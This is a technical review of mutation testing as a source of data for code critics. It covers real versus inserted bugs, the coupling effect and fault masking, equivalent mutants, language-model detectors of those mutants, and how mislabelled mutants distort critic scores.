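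*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of inserted bugs with models' own mistakes. The researchers collected four faulty programs for each of 127 tasks. People made the first by applying one to four small edits to the reference solution, similar to what a mutation tool does. Two more were models' failed attempts at the task, and the fourth was a model's failed attempt that people had edited further. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 repaired each kind and the average share of the test suite that the faulty programs failed.

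| Source of the bug | Repaired without test output | Repaired with test output | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's edits to the reference | 67.7% | 67.7% | 66.2% |
| People's edits to a model's failed attempt | 36.2% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Failed attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 19.7% | 44.9% | 64.5% |
| Failed attempt by gpt-oss-20b | 17.3% | 50.4% | 53.5% |

The tasks were the same throughout, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. The models' failed attempts also broke no more tests than the inserted bugs did, so by that measure they were at least as close to correct behavior, yet GPT-5.2 repaired them much less often. A likely reason is that an inserted bug leaves most of the correct solution intact, whereas a failed attempt may contain no correct solution to restore. Seeing the test output helped GPT-5.2 a great deal with the failed attempts but not with the inserted bugs. This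 suggests that many of the models' errors concerned what the task required, although repair rates are only indirect evidence.

The kinds of bug also differed between the models. Choi and colleagues had another model classify the bugs and found that gpt-oss-20b tended to miss edge cases and constraints, while the smaller Qwen model more often misused types and libraries. A critic's data would therefore have to suit the models whose code it will review, and might need updating when those models change.

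### Misreadings and rewrites

In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) simulated misreadings of a task by replacing one word in its description, for example "even" with "odd", and having GPT-3.5 write a program for the altered task. Across 29 small Java problems, these programs differed from the reference by 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for mutants from a tool that replaces single tokens. But among programs that failed at least one test, the two groups were about equally close to the reference in behavior, with the misread programs failing 47 percent of the tests and the mutants 40 percent.

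Most of that distance came from GPT-3.5 writing the solution its own way, not from the misreading. Even when it worked from the unaltered description, its programs differed from the reference by 63 tokens. Distance from a reference is therefore a poor measure of how large a model's mistake is. Wang and colleagues' method of repairing each program as written is slower but measures this better.

People also write programs that are far from the version they eventually get right. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, collected about 3,000 submissions by seven users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, and paired failed attempts with the same person's later accepted solution. They discarded about 900 submissions as likely rewrites because less than 60 percent of the lines matched, and kept 567 pairs. The threshold is strict for short programs, since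 changing three lines out of ten lowers the match to 54 percent. Some of the 900 were probably ordinary fixes, but starting over still seems common when the difficulty lies in the algorithm.

Model-written code isn't always the harder case, either. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared solutions from a GPT model with human ones and found that the model's had fewer bugs, and that its bugs often took less effort to fix. On competition-level problems, though, the model's solutions sometimes had serious structural faults that the human ones did not.

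No study has yet repeated the search for chains of mutations on errors from current models, so the share of these errors that operators could reproduce is unknown. The evidence on repair and on misread tasks suggests that the share is small for errors of understanding and larger for slips such as a wrong constant or a missing check. Data builders could partly narrow the gap between mutants and real errors by mutating correct solutions that models wrote, instead of a single human reference. The mutants would have the style and structure of the code under review, but they would still start from a correct reading of the task.

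## Do tests that catch mutants also catch real faults?

The coupling effect is the claim that tests which kill mutants usually catch real mistakes too. If this is true, it hardly matters to testers that mutants rarely look like real mistakes. People who build data for code critics also rely on this claim, because they normally use tests to decide which programs to label correct. If a test suite kills every mutant but misses real faults, some programs labeled correct will be faulty. All the evidence comes from running code, so it doesn't show whether anything similar holds for a critic that only reads code.

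### Two versions of the claim

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) defines a complex fault as coupled to a group of simple faults if any test that exposes the whole group also exposes the complex fault. The coupling effect is the claim that most complex faults are coupled to simple ones.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce explain in *The Theory of Composite Faults* (2017) that Jeff Offutt separated two versions of the coupling effect. The narrower one, the mutation coupling effect, is that tests killing all first-order mutants will also kill most higher-order mutants. The general coupling effect concerns any complex fault, including those programmers make by accident.

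The narrower version is easy to check, because a tool can produce both first-order and higher-order mutants. In early experiments by Lipton, Sayward and Offutt, tests that killed the first-order mutants also killed up to 99 percent of the second-order mutants and 99 percent of a sample of third-order ones. These results would extend to real faults if real faults were combinations of mutants, but existing operators could rebuild only 3 to 6 percent of the real changes in the Defects4J experiment described earlier. The general version therefore needs separate evidence.

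### When one fault hides another

The function `largest` shows how the coupling effect can fail. The tests [1, 2, 3], [2, 1] and [1, 2] kill all four non-equivalent first-order mutants but miss the second-order mutant described earlier:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[1]
    for x in xs[0:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Starting with `xs[1]` would make the function fail on [2, 1], but looping over the whole list hides the error. This is fault masking, in which one fault cancels the effect of another on a particular input. Only a single-element list still exposes the mutant, because `xs[1]` does not exist and the program crashes.

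A tester could also have chosen just two tests, [1, 2] and [5]. The list [1, 2] kills three of the four first-order mutants, and [5] kills the fourth, which starts with `xs[1]`. Both suites have a perfect mutation score, but only this suite also kills the second-order mutant, because it happened to kill the `xs[1]` mutant with a short list. The coupling effect is therefore a statistical claim. One exception does not refute it, and a perfect score does not guarantee that the tests will catch a particular complex fault.

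### Why masking should be rare

An early theory by Wah, which Gopinath and colleagues summarize, treats a program as a chain of functions. Each function takes one of n possible values and returns one of the same n values, and a fault replaces a function with any other, all equally likely. In this model, about 1/n of the programs with several faults survive one test input, and about 1/n² survive two. Wah also found that masking becomes more common as the number of functions in the chain approaches n, and that cutting a suite down to the fewest possible tests increases the risk of masking. The `largest` example fits this warning about small suites, because only the test [2, 1] killed the `xs[1]` mutant, so the second change only had to mask the fault on that one test.

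Real functions often return a different type of value from the one they receive. Gopinath and colleagues allow for this and consider a program with two steps, g followed by h, and a fault in each. Suppose a test detects the fault in g when h is correct. Then the faulty g passes a wrong value to h. The fault in h masks the fault in g only if the faulty h happens to turn that wrong value into the right final result.

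If h has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, there are nᵐ different functions that could take its place. Masking requires one particular output for one particular input and leaves the other outputs free, which nᵐ⁻¹ of the functions satisfy. If all the functions are equally likely, then:

probability of masking = nᵐ⁻¹ ÷ nᵐ = 1/n

The test therefore still detects the combined fault with probability 1 − 1/n. Masking happens half the time if h can only return true or false, but only one time in a million if h can return any of a million values.

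Repeating the two steps in a loop does not change the result. After the first pass, 1/n of the values are right by accident. In the second pass, 1/n of those stay right and 1/n of the wrong values become right, so the total is 1/n again. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Wah's result, masking does not become more common as programs grow.

The weak point is the assumption that a fault replaces h with a random function. In `largest`, h is the loop, and because it runs over the whole list, it corrects a wrong starting value however many values the function could return. Gopinath and colleagues accept that real faults tend to resemble the correct code. They argue that this should make masking even rarer, because a slightly altered h will usually handle the wrong value as the original h did, but they left this to be checked by experiment.

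The theory also leaves out faults whose parts can't be assigned to separate steps. For example, a function might swap two values with the Python line `x, y = y, x`. Changing both names on the right gives `x, y = x, y`, which does nothing. Neither change comes before the other, so Gopinath and colleagues count the result as a new fault in its own right.

They used 25 Java projects from Apache Commons, a collection of open-source libraries. They reversed past code changes one at a time in the latest version of each project and kept the reversals that made tests fail. They then combined these reversals in 1,126 random pairs. Of the tests that failed for a reversal on its own, 99.9 percent also failed for the pair. In the mathematics library, they combined up to 64 reversals at once, and the figure was still 99 percent. Masking was common in only one project, where the average number of failing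 tests fell from 4.8 to 1.6 when they combined the reversals.

This is good evidence that unrelated faults in a large program seldom hide each other. It is weaker evidence about two faults in the same short function, because many random pairs were probably in parts of the program that never interact. The tests also already detected each part of the combined fault. A programmer's mistake may have no parts that correspond to mutants, so the experiment cannot show that killing mutants is enough to catch it.

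### Matching real faults with mutants

Just and colleagues looked for the connection directly, using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they prepared two test suites that differed by one test, which failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one. They then made about 230,000 mutants of the fixed versions by changing constants, operators and conditions and deleting statements. They counted a fault as coupled if the extra test killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed.

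By this measure, 73 percent of the faults were coupled to mutants. Part of the reason is that some of the extra tests ran code that no earlier test had reached. Those tests killed 28 additional mutants on average, and 94 percent of them killed at least one. Extra tests that ran no new lines killed only two more mutants on average, and 41 percent of them killed none.

A stronger version of an existing operator would have helped with 25 of the remaining 95 faults, for example one that deletes `return` statements or swaps two arguments. Another 7 needed a new operator, such as one that removes a call that only converts a value. The researchers found no suitable operator for the other 63, which are 18 percent of all the faults.

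More than half of those 63 faults were incorrect algorithms that developers had to rewrite or modify. Others involved unnecessary code that developers later deleted, or the limits of computer arithmetic. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. With Java's standard 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 also gives zero, because the true result is too large to store. The corrected check compares each number with zero separately, and no small change to it recreates the original fault.

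A fault can also lack a matching mutant because other tests have already killed every mutant that could match it. In one case, a developer read a value directly instead of calling a function that first checks whether the value exists. Other tests had already killed every mutant of that function, so the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. A tester looking at surviving mutants would have had no reason to write it.

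In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Google's researchers found a similar share of coupled faults in a larger and more varied sample of 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go programs. They mutated the code before and after each fix and looked for mutants that appeared in both versions, survived the tests that existed before the fix, and were killed only by the tests that exposed the bug. About 70 percent of the bugs had at least one such mutant. If the tool had shown the developer that mutant when the bug first entered the code, it would have revealed a gap in the tests near the bug. A coverage report would not have revealed it, because existing tests already ran that code.

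The figure may be somewhat too high because many of the fixes were large. The median fix affected 46.5 lines and the average was 213, so many fixes had plenty of places to insert a mutant. Tests that accompany a large fix may kill mutants that have little to do with the bug.

Both studies also measured the connection in the opposite direction from the one a tester needs, showing that a test that catches the fault usually kills a new mutant. A tester starts with the surviving mutant, writes a test that kills it and hopes the test will also catch the fault. In `largest`, both [2, 1] and [5] kill the `xs[1]` mutant, but only [5] catches the second-order fault.

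Just and colleagues came closer to the tester's situation by automatically generating 35,141 test suites. For 194 of the faults, some suites detected the fault and others missed it. The researchers compared the mutation scores of these suites, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of the 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher scores. This supports the general coupling effect, although it does not show how much of the difference in scores comes from the number of tests in a suite.

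### Which operators come closest

Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023), set a stricter standard. For 144 faults from the Defects4J collection, they applied 31 operators to the lines that each fix had changed, producing 32,002 mutants. They called a mutant strongly coupled if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons.

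Only 10 percent of the mutants met this standard, but 74 of the 144 faults had at least one that did. The share of faults with such a mutant ranged from 27 percent in a compiler to 60 percent in a mathematics library. In the compiler, many mutants triggered internal consistency checks, so they failed differently from the real fault. The overall share may be too high because Gay and Salahirad excluded some faults for which their tool could not make any mutants.

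They also scored each mutant from 0 (did not compile) to 10 (strongly coupled). A mutant scored lower if tests failed for other reasons or if additional tests failed. The table shows the results for some operators.

| Operator | Mutants | Median score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a different method for setting a value | 2 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Replace a combined assignment, such as `+=` with `/=` | 18 | 10 | 8.8 |
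| Delete `super`, which refers to a parent class | 3 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Insert a logical operator, such as "not" | 329 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Return a different variable or method result of a suitable type | 3,706 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Replace a comparison operator | 1,116 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | 396 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Insert `this`, which refers to the current object | 669 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Insert `super` | 976 | 0 | 0.0 |

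The top three operators produced only 23 mutants in total, and all 18 mutants from the combined-assignment operator came from the mathematics library, so the results for logical operators and return values are more reliable. Similarly, Just and colleagues found that deleted statements and changes to logical and comparison operators were coupled to real faults more often than other changes. The operators at the bottom of the table mostly produced code that did not compile. A better tool could avoid much of this by first checking, for instance, whether a class has a parent.

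Arithmetic changes had a low median but varied widely. Some strongly resembled the real fault, while others went undetected or made only unrelated tests fail. One operator, which replaces returned values with other variables, method results or constants, produced 58 percent of all the mutants, so the study's overall percentages depend heavily on it. A tool with a different mix of operators could give quite different percentages even if each operator worked just as well.

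### The effect of test-suite size

A large test suite kills more mutants and catches more faults than a small one because it contains more tests. Mutants killed and faults caught would therefore rise together even if mutants had nothing in common with real faults. Just and colleagues controlled for which code the tests ran, but not for the number of tests. Earlier studies had also reached different conclusions about the strength of the connection. Andrews and colleagues found that tests detected mutants and real faults in the program Space at almost the same rate. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the study with another mutation tool and found only a weak correlation for Space.

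Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, measured the effect of test suite size using 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes from a large pool of tests and calculated the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it detected the fault, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

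Even so, the suites with the highest scores caught more faults. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top tenth of suites, ranked by mutation score, with random suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly better at detecting 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For these faults, the chance of detection rose by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 points in C. The top suites were not significantly better at detecting the other 93 Java faults.

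The weak correlation and the better results at the highest mutation scores are compatible because only a few mutants behave like any given fault. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares which tests fail on the mutant and which fail on the fault, half of the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more. But only about 1 percent of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. Most of the difference between two suites' scores therefore comes from mutants unrelated to the fault. A suite that kills nearly all mutants is more likely to have killed the few relevant ones.

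Anyone who uses tests to label programs for a critic can use surviving mutants to find missing tests, but the mutation score is only a rough measure of test quality. Two suites with similar scores may miss very different faults, and raising a middling score slightly may not make the labels any more accurate.

### Faults written by language models

All of these faults came from human programmers. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about code from five language models: Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The models wrote 233,300 Python programs for four sets of tasks. They wrote half from the original task descriptions and half from versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or otherwise defective.

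The researchers counted a program as faulty if its output differed from the reference solution's on at least one test, which gave 73,785 faulty programs. They discarded 43,272 of these as too easy, because at least a quarter of the tests exposed them. From the rest they kept only the hardest fault for each task and model, which left 6,066.

Next, a language model wrote a pool of tests for each faulty program. The researchers built test suites from each pool using one of three standards: mutation score, statement coverage (the share of lines that the tests run), or branch coverage (which also requires each condition to come out both true and false). They drew tests at random and kept each one that improved the suite by that standard, until the suite did as well as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and standard.

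Hamidi and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference give different outputs. It detects the fault only if its expected value also shows that the output is wrong. On average, suites chosen by mutation score triggered 32.2 percent of the faults, compared with 32.9 percent for statement coverage and 38.9 percent for branch coverage. All three kinds of suite detected only 1 to 2 percent. The researchers conclude that mutants, which are coupled to human faults, do not seem to be coupled to the faults that language models make.

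The low detection rate is not evidence for this conclusion, because the tests came from a model that had seen the faulty program. Such a model often takes the program's wrong output to be the expected one, so a test can run an input that triggers the fault and still pass. When the researchers had a model write new expected values from the task description alone, the detection rate of the mutation-based suites rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1 to 29 percent. The triggering rate is the relevant figure because the coupling effect concerns which inputs the tests contain.

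That rate is low partly because the researchers deliberately kept only the 6,066 faults that were hardest to trigger, which make up 8 percent of the faulty programs. If a quarter of all tests expose a fault, ten tests drawn at random will miss it only about 6 percent of the time, so almost any reasonable suite would have caught most of the discarded faults. Leaving out easy faults makes sense for comparing test suites, but the resulting rate does not apply to language models' mistakes in general.

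The study also contains no human faults chosen in the same way. The 73 percent that Just and colleagues reported is not a fair comparison, because they asked whether a test that catches the fault kills an additional mutant, whereas Hamidi and colleagues asked whether a suite that kills the mutants triggers the fault. The automatically generated suites in the earlier study are a closer comparison. The test generator EvoSuite produced some suites to kill mutants, which detected the human fault 24 percent of the time, and others to maximize branch coverage, which detected it 21 percent of the time. That study used larger programs and a different method, but its rates are no evidence that mutants work better for human faults than for those of language models.

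The ranking of the three standards also depends on the tasks. The table gives the share of faults that the suites triggered, averaged over the five models. MBPP is a set of short beginner-level problems, and NaturalCodeBench is meant to resemble everyday programming work.

| Tasks | Faults | Mutation score | Branch coverage | Statement coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 520 | 17% | 18% | 15% |
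| MBPP | 1,530 | 27% | 50% | 34% |
| BigCodeBench | 3,925 | 47% | 44% | 40% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 91 | 39% | 44% | 42% |
| All, each set counted equally | 6,066 | 32% | 39% | 33% |
| All, each fault counted equally | 6,066 | 40% | 44% | 37% |

Branch coverage leads overall because of its results on MBPP. On BigCodeBench, which supplied almost two-thirds of the faults, mutation did slightly better. The study's overall averages give the 91 faults from NaturalCodeBench as much weight as the 3,925 from BigCodeBench. Counting each fault equally narrows the gap between mutation and branch coverage and puts mutation ahead of statement coverage. The abstract's claim that mutation testing marginally outperforms coverage is true of BigCodeBench but not of the overall averages.

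These rates also do not account for the number of tests. Hamidi and colleagues compared suites at equal effort on faults from GPT-4.1-mini, and mutation-based suites triggered the most faults on BigCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench. On MBPP, both kinds of coverage-based suites overtook them once the suites included most of their tests.

The defective task descriptions also complicate the result. If a description omits a requirement, a program can follow the description and still differ from the reference solution, which makes it faulty by the study's definition. Its code may contain nothing related to the missing requirement, and a tester trying to catch mutants of that code would then have no reason to check the requirement.

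It therefore matters which program the researchers mutated, and the paper does not make this clear. In the earlier example, the task asks for the number furthest from zero. If a model writes the ordinary `largest` instead, the tests [1, 2] and [5] kill all the non-equivalent mutants of that program. But neither test contains a negative number, so neither triggers the fault.

The correct solution compares `abs(x)` with `abs(best)`. Any list whose correct answer is a negative number that does not come first will kill a mutant that compares plain `x` with `abs(best)`. For example, [1, −2] kills it because the correct answer is −2 and the mutant returns 1. The model's program also returns 1, so the same test triggers its fault. A tester would find this fault by writing tests to kill mutants of the correct solution, but not by writing tests to kill mutants of the faulty program.

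For human faults, it may matter less whether the fixed or the faulty program is mutated. Papadakis and colleagues mutated only fixed versions, but they cite an earlier study that found little difference in coupling between fixed and faulty versions. The Google study required each mutant to exist in both versions and still found matching mutants for most of the bugs. A human fix usually leaves most of a large program unchanged, so most mutants are the same before and after it. A model's short program may have little in common with the reference solution, especially if the model misread the task.

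An ordinary tester has only the program under test to mutate, but someone building data for a critic often has a reference solution as well. Mutating the reference is then the better way to check the tests, because its mutants can reveal that the tests don't check a requirement that the programs under review don't implement.

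## Which mutants are not bugs at all?

Two of the six mutants of `largest`, the ones with `x >= best` and `xs[0:]`, are equivalent to the original, so a critic that accepts them is right.

### Equivalent on which inputs?

The `>=` mutant is equivalent if the lists contain only integers or if only the numerical value of the result matters. Otherwise, its printed output can differ from the original's. On the list [1, 1.0], the original returns the integer 1, while the mutant moves on to the equal second number and returns 1.0. The two values are equal in Python, so a test that expects 1 passes either way, but a program that prints the result will show "1" with the original and "1.0" with the mutant.

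A limit on the inputs can also make a buggy mutant equivalent to the original. The second-order mutant that starts from `xs[1]` and loops over the whole list crashes only when the list has one element, so it is equivalent if the task's inputs always have at least two numbers.

Anyone who labels mutants therefore has to decide what a test may observe. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) allowed tests to call a Java program's ordinary interface and inspect the results, but not to measure time or access the program's private members. By their definition, a mutant that gives the same results but takes ten times as long is still equivalent. That definition would be wrong for a critic whose task descriptions include a time limit.

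*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to write mutants and tests. The paper counts a mutant as different from the original code if it changes any value inside the function, even if the change never reaches the output. This definition suited the researchers' purpose, but in a critic's data it would label as buggy some code that always gives the right result.

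### Why no tool can find them all

Baldwin and Sayward (1979), in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*, gave a short proof that no procedure can recognize every equivalent mutant. They used a Fortran program with a jump instruction. In Python, the same idea looks like this:

```python
def f(n):
    if True:
        return p1(n)
    return p2(n)
```

Changing `True` to `False` makes the function return `p2(n)` instead of `p1(n)`. The mutant is equivalent only if `p1` and `p2` agree on every input, and they could be any two functions. A tool that could determine whether any mutant is equivalent could therefore determine whether any two functions are equivalent.

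No procedure can determine whether two functions are equivalent in every case, even if the functions always finish. Suppose `p1(n)` runs some other program for n steps and returns 1 if that program has finished by then and 0 if not, while `p2(n)` always returns 0. The two functions are equivalent exactly when the other program never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

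Many individual cases are still easy to decide. Proving that a mutant is a bug is also much easier than proving that it isn't, because it takes only one input for which the mutant's output differs from the original program's.

### From 3 percent to 45 percent

Published shares of equivalent mutants differ widely, mainly because some researchers count all mutants and others only those that survive the tests. Killed mutants cannot be equivalent. If 5 percent of all mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80 percent, then the equivalent ones make up a quarter of the rest:

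share among survivors = share among all mutants ÷ share that survives = 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 25 percent

Kushigian and colleagues inspected 1,992 unkilled mutants from seven Java projects by hand and found 215 equivalent ones. From these they estimated what share of all mutants in each project were equivalent. Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, took 20 mutants from each of seven Java programs, choosing ones that the tests had run but not killed. The researchers at Meta checked 381 mutants that a language model had written and that had passed the existing tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) gives figures for software that controls machinery (cyber-physical systems).

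| Source | Share of all mutants | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Kushigian and colleagues | 1.8% to 5.2%, median 3.0% | not reported |
| Schuler and Zeller | 7.4% | 45% |
| *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* | not reported | 36% |
| *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, citing other studies | 17% to 22% | 42% in one study |

The share of equivalent mutants also depends on the operator. In Schuler and Zeller's sample, 56 percent of the surviving constant changes were equivalent, compared with 17 percent of the negated conditions, of which there were only 12. Some older tools have an operator that inserts `++`, which adds one to a variable and has no effect if the program never reads that variable again. Kushigian and colleagues attribute their low figures partly to their tool's lack of such operators.

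The share of equivalent mutants among survivors also rises as tests improve. Schuler and Zeller point out that with a perfect test suite, every surviving mutant would be equivalent. Anyone building a critic's dataset who wants bugs that good tests miss has to look among the survivors, where the labels are least reliable.

### Compilers, simple rules and people

Baldwin and Sayward also suggested a partial remedy, which is to detect equivalent mutants with the techniques that compilers use to justify optimizations. An optimization must preserve what a program does, so these techniques can also show that some mutants don't change the program's behavior. Papadakis, Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a simple procedure for C, called Trivial Compiler Equivalence, and Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues extended it to Java. A tool compiles the original and the mutant with optimization on, and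 if the compiled code is identical, the mutant is equivalent. Comparing mutants with each other in the same way finds duplicates.

This method makes practically no false identifications, but it misses most equivalent mutants. Of the 215 equivalent mutants that Kushigian and colleagues had found by hand, it recognized 3 percent with the ordinary Java compiler and 5 percent with an additional optimizer. It is unlikely to do better in Python, whose standard compiler optimizes very little. For both equivalent mutants of `largest`, that compiler produces instructions that differ from the original's.

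Kushigian and colleagues wrote ten rules of their own after studying why mutants were equivalent. In 2 percent of cases the program could never reach the changed code. In 67 percent the changed code ran but left every value as it was, and in 31 percent a value changed but the change never reached the output. Many of these cases followed common patterns. For example, programmers often give a variable an initial value of 0 and then assign another value before reading it, so changing the 0 to a 1 has no effect. Similarly, a loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is `i < n` or `i != n`.

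The rules recognized 29 percent of the 215 mutants. On a larger set of 1.2 million mutants, they found 8,776 equivalent ones in about 75 minutes of computing, while comparing optimized compiled code found 2,124 in 2,938 hours. Java methods that compare two objects often start with a shortcut that checks whether they are the same object. One rule treats removing this shortcut as harmless, which is true only if the rest of the method is correct.

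People can judge the remaining cases, but slowly. Kushigian and colleagues needed five minutes per mutant on average and more than an hour for one of them. Schuler and Zeller needed over 14 minutes on average and up to 130 minutes. At five minutes each, 10,000 mutants would take more than 800 hours. Human labels are also not fully reliable. Schuler and Zeller proved that a mutant was a real change by writing a test that killed it, but they relied only on their own reading of the code to label a mutant "equivalent". In Kushigian and colleagues' larger study, one person judged each mutant and discussed only the doubtful ones with colleagues, so a confident mistake could have gone unnoticed.

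### Language models as detectors

A language model can read both programs and judge whether they are equivalent in less than a second. Precision and recall measure how good its judgments are. Precision is the share of the mutants it calls equivalent that really are, and recall is the share of the equivalent mutants it finds.

At Meta, the equivalent-mutant detector had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47 when the researchers counted "unsure" as "equivalent". Many of its misses were mutants in which the model that wrote them had only added a comment announcing a bug, and the comment led the detector to misclassify them as real changes. Once the researchers removed added comments and automatically discarded mutants identical to the original, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96. They warn that these scores reflect easy mutants more than a good detector. A person had found the answer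 obvious for all but 10 of the 381 mutants.

Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, ran a harder and broader test. They used 3,302 pairs of original and mutant code from 19 Java programs and 1,088 pairs from 18 C programs. All the pairs had known labels and no comments. They used half of the pairs for training and half for testing, and compared 13 language models, some trained for the task and others only prompted.

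Small models trained on the task did best. The main measure was the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| | Java | C |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | UniXCoder | CodeT5+ |
| F1-score | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| Equivalent mutants in the test | 249 of 1,650 | 453 of 544 |
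| Equivalent mutants found | about 160 | about 438 |
| Real changes wrongly called equivalent | about 9 | about 11 |
| Share of equivalent mutants left after filtering | 6%, down from 15% | 16%, down from 83% |

A data builder who filtered mutants with the Java detector would thus lose very few real bugs but keep more than a third of the false ones. The C figures are harder to apply, because equivalent mutants hardly ever make up 83 percent of a real collection.

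Models may also score lower than this on new code. Shu and colleagues divided the pairs at random, so mutants of the same program appear in both halves, and a model could learn facts about those 37 programs that don't help elsewhere. They did not test Python. One way to do so would be to use *EquiBench* (2025), which tests how well models judge equivalence on 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages, including Python.

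Models that Shu and colleagues only prompted did badly. A 2023 version of GPT-4, given no examples, scored 54 percent on Java and 19 percent on C. Its C scores imply that it recognized 23 of 453 equivalent mutants, so it called almost every altered program different from the original. A critic that did the same would raise a false alarm on nearly every harmless change. The study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and current models would probably do much better.

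Shu and colleagues also classified 129 mistakes by the trained models:

| What the model got wrong | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Operators that change a variable as they read it, such as `--` | 37 |
| Comparisons that overlap in part, such as `>=` and `==` | 33 |
| A limit on a value that earlier lines had set | 32 |
| Expressions that are equal by the rules of algebra | 19 |
| Comparisons with the opposite meaning, such as `>=` and `<` | 4 |
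| Comparisons in the reverse direction, such as `>=` and `<=` | 4 |

One of the mistakes concerned code for avoiding aircraft collisions. The original checked that the vertical separation was at least a minimum, and the mutant checked that it was exactly the minimum. The model classified the two as equivalent, although they give different results for every separation above the minimum.

### What a wrong label costs

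Suppose a test set for critics contains 500 correct programs and 500 mutants labeled "buggy", and 10 percent of the mutants are equivalent. A perfect critic rejects the 450 real bugs and accepts the 50 equivalent mutants. Those 50 count as missed bugs, so the critic's detection rate is 90 percent and its overall accuracy is 95 percent. A critic can score higher only by wrongly rejecting equivalent mutants.

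Suppose a critic finds only 92 percent of the real bugs but also rejects 80 percent of the equivalent mutants because they look altered. It gets credit for 414 real bugs and 40 false ones, or 454 out of 500 (90.8 percent). If it also accepts all 500 unaltered programs, it scores higher than the perfect critic. A builder who chose by score would therefore pick the critic that misses more bugs and raises more false alarms.

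Wrong labels do more damage in training when they follow a pattern. Random ones partly cancel out, because similar programs elsewhere in the data have the right label. Equivalent mutants produce systematic errors. A tool that changes `>` to `>=` will do so in every loop that searches for a maximum, and the label will be "buggy" every time. More data of this kind reinforces the mistake, and the critic will then flag such a loop when a programmer happens to write `>=`.

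### The bugs that a killed-only filter removes

The usual way to exclude mutants that aren't bugs is to keep only killed mutants, as Bottman and Oblomkov do. Ribeiro and colleagues do the same and describe the mutants that pass the tests as equivalent. Some of them surely are, but others are bugs that the tests didn't trigger.

How many bugs the filter loses depends on how often they cause a failure. If a mutant gives a wrong result on a fraction q of all inputs, and the tests are n inputs drawn at random, then each test misses it with probability 1 − q, and all of them miss it with probability:

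P(survives) = (1 − q)ⁿ

| Fraction of inputs that fail | Survives 50 tests | Survives 500 tests | Survives 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 61% | 5% |

The faulty version of `largest` that returns `max([0] + xs)` belongs in the last row. It is wrong only when every number is negative. If a list has ten numbers, each equally likely to be negative or positive, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. A test on fifty such lists would miss the bug 95 percent of the time.

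If a tool produced 100 subtle bugs of this kind and 100 obvious ones that fail on a fifth of all inputs, the filter would keep about five of the subtle bugs and all of the obvious ones. Subtle bugs would drop from half of the data to about a twentieth. The loss is easy to overlook because a test set put through the same filter also contains few subtle bugs for the critic to miss.

A good tester deliberately tries inputs such as a list of negative numbers or a list with one element, rather than random ones, so the calculation is too pessimistic for the failures those inputs expose. It still applies to failures that nobody thought of.

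Testing with more inputs helps, and this is easier for a data builder than for an ordinary tester because the original program serves as the oracle. A tool can generate inputs and compare the two programs' outputs automatically, so nobody has to write down expected values. If a random input exposes a mutant with probability q, about 3 ÷ q inputs are enough to catch it 95 percent of the time, or 3,000 when q is 0.001. This takes moments for a short function but may not be feasible for a program that needs a database or a network connection.

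Alimadadi and Gharachorlu use a milder filter in PyTation. They monitor the program while the tests run and drop a mutant only if it changes neither the sequence of executed steps nor the program's internal values. This keeps some bugs that alter a value without making a test fail, but it still drops any bug that appears only on inputs the tests don't contain.

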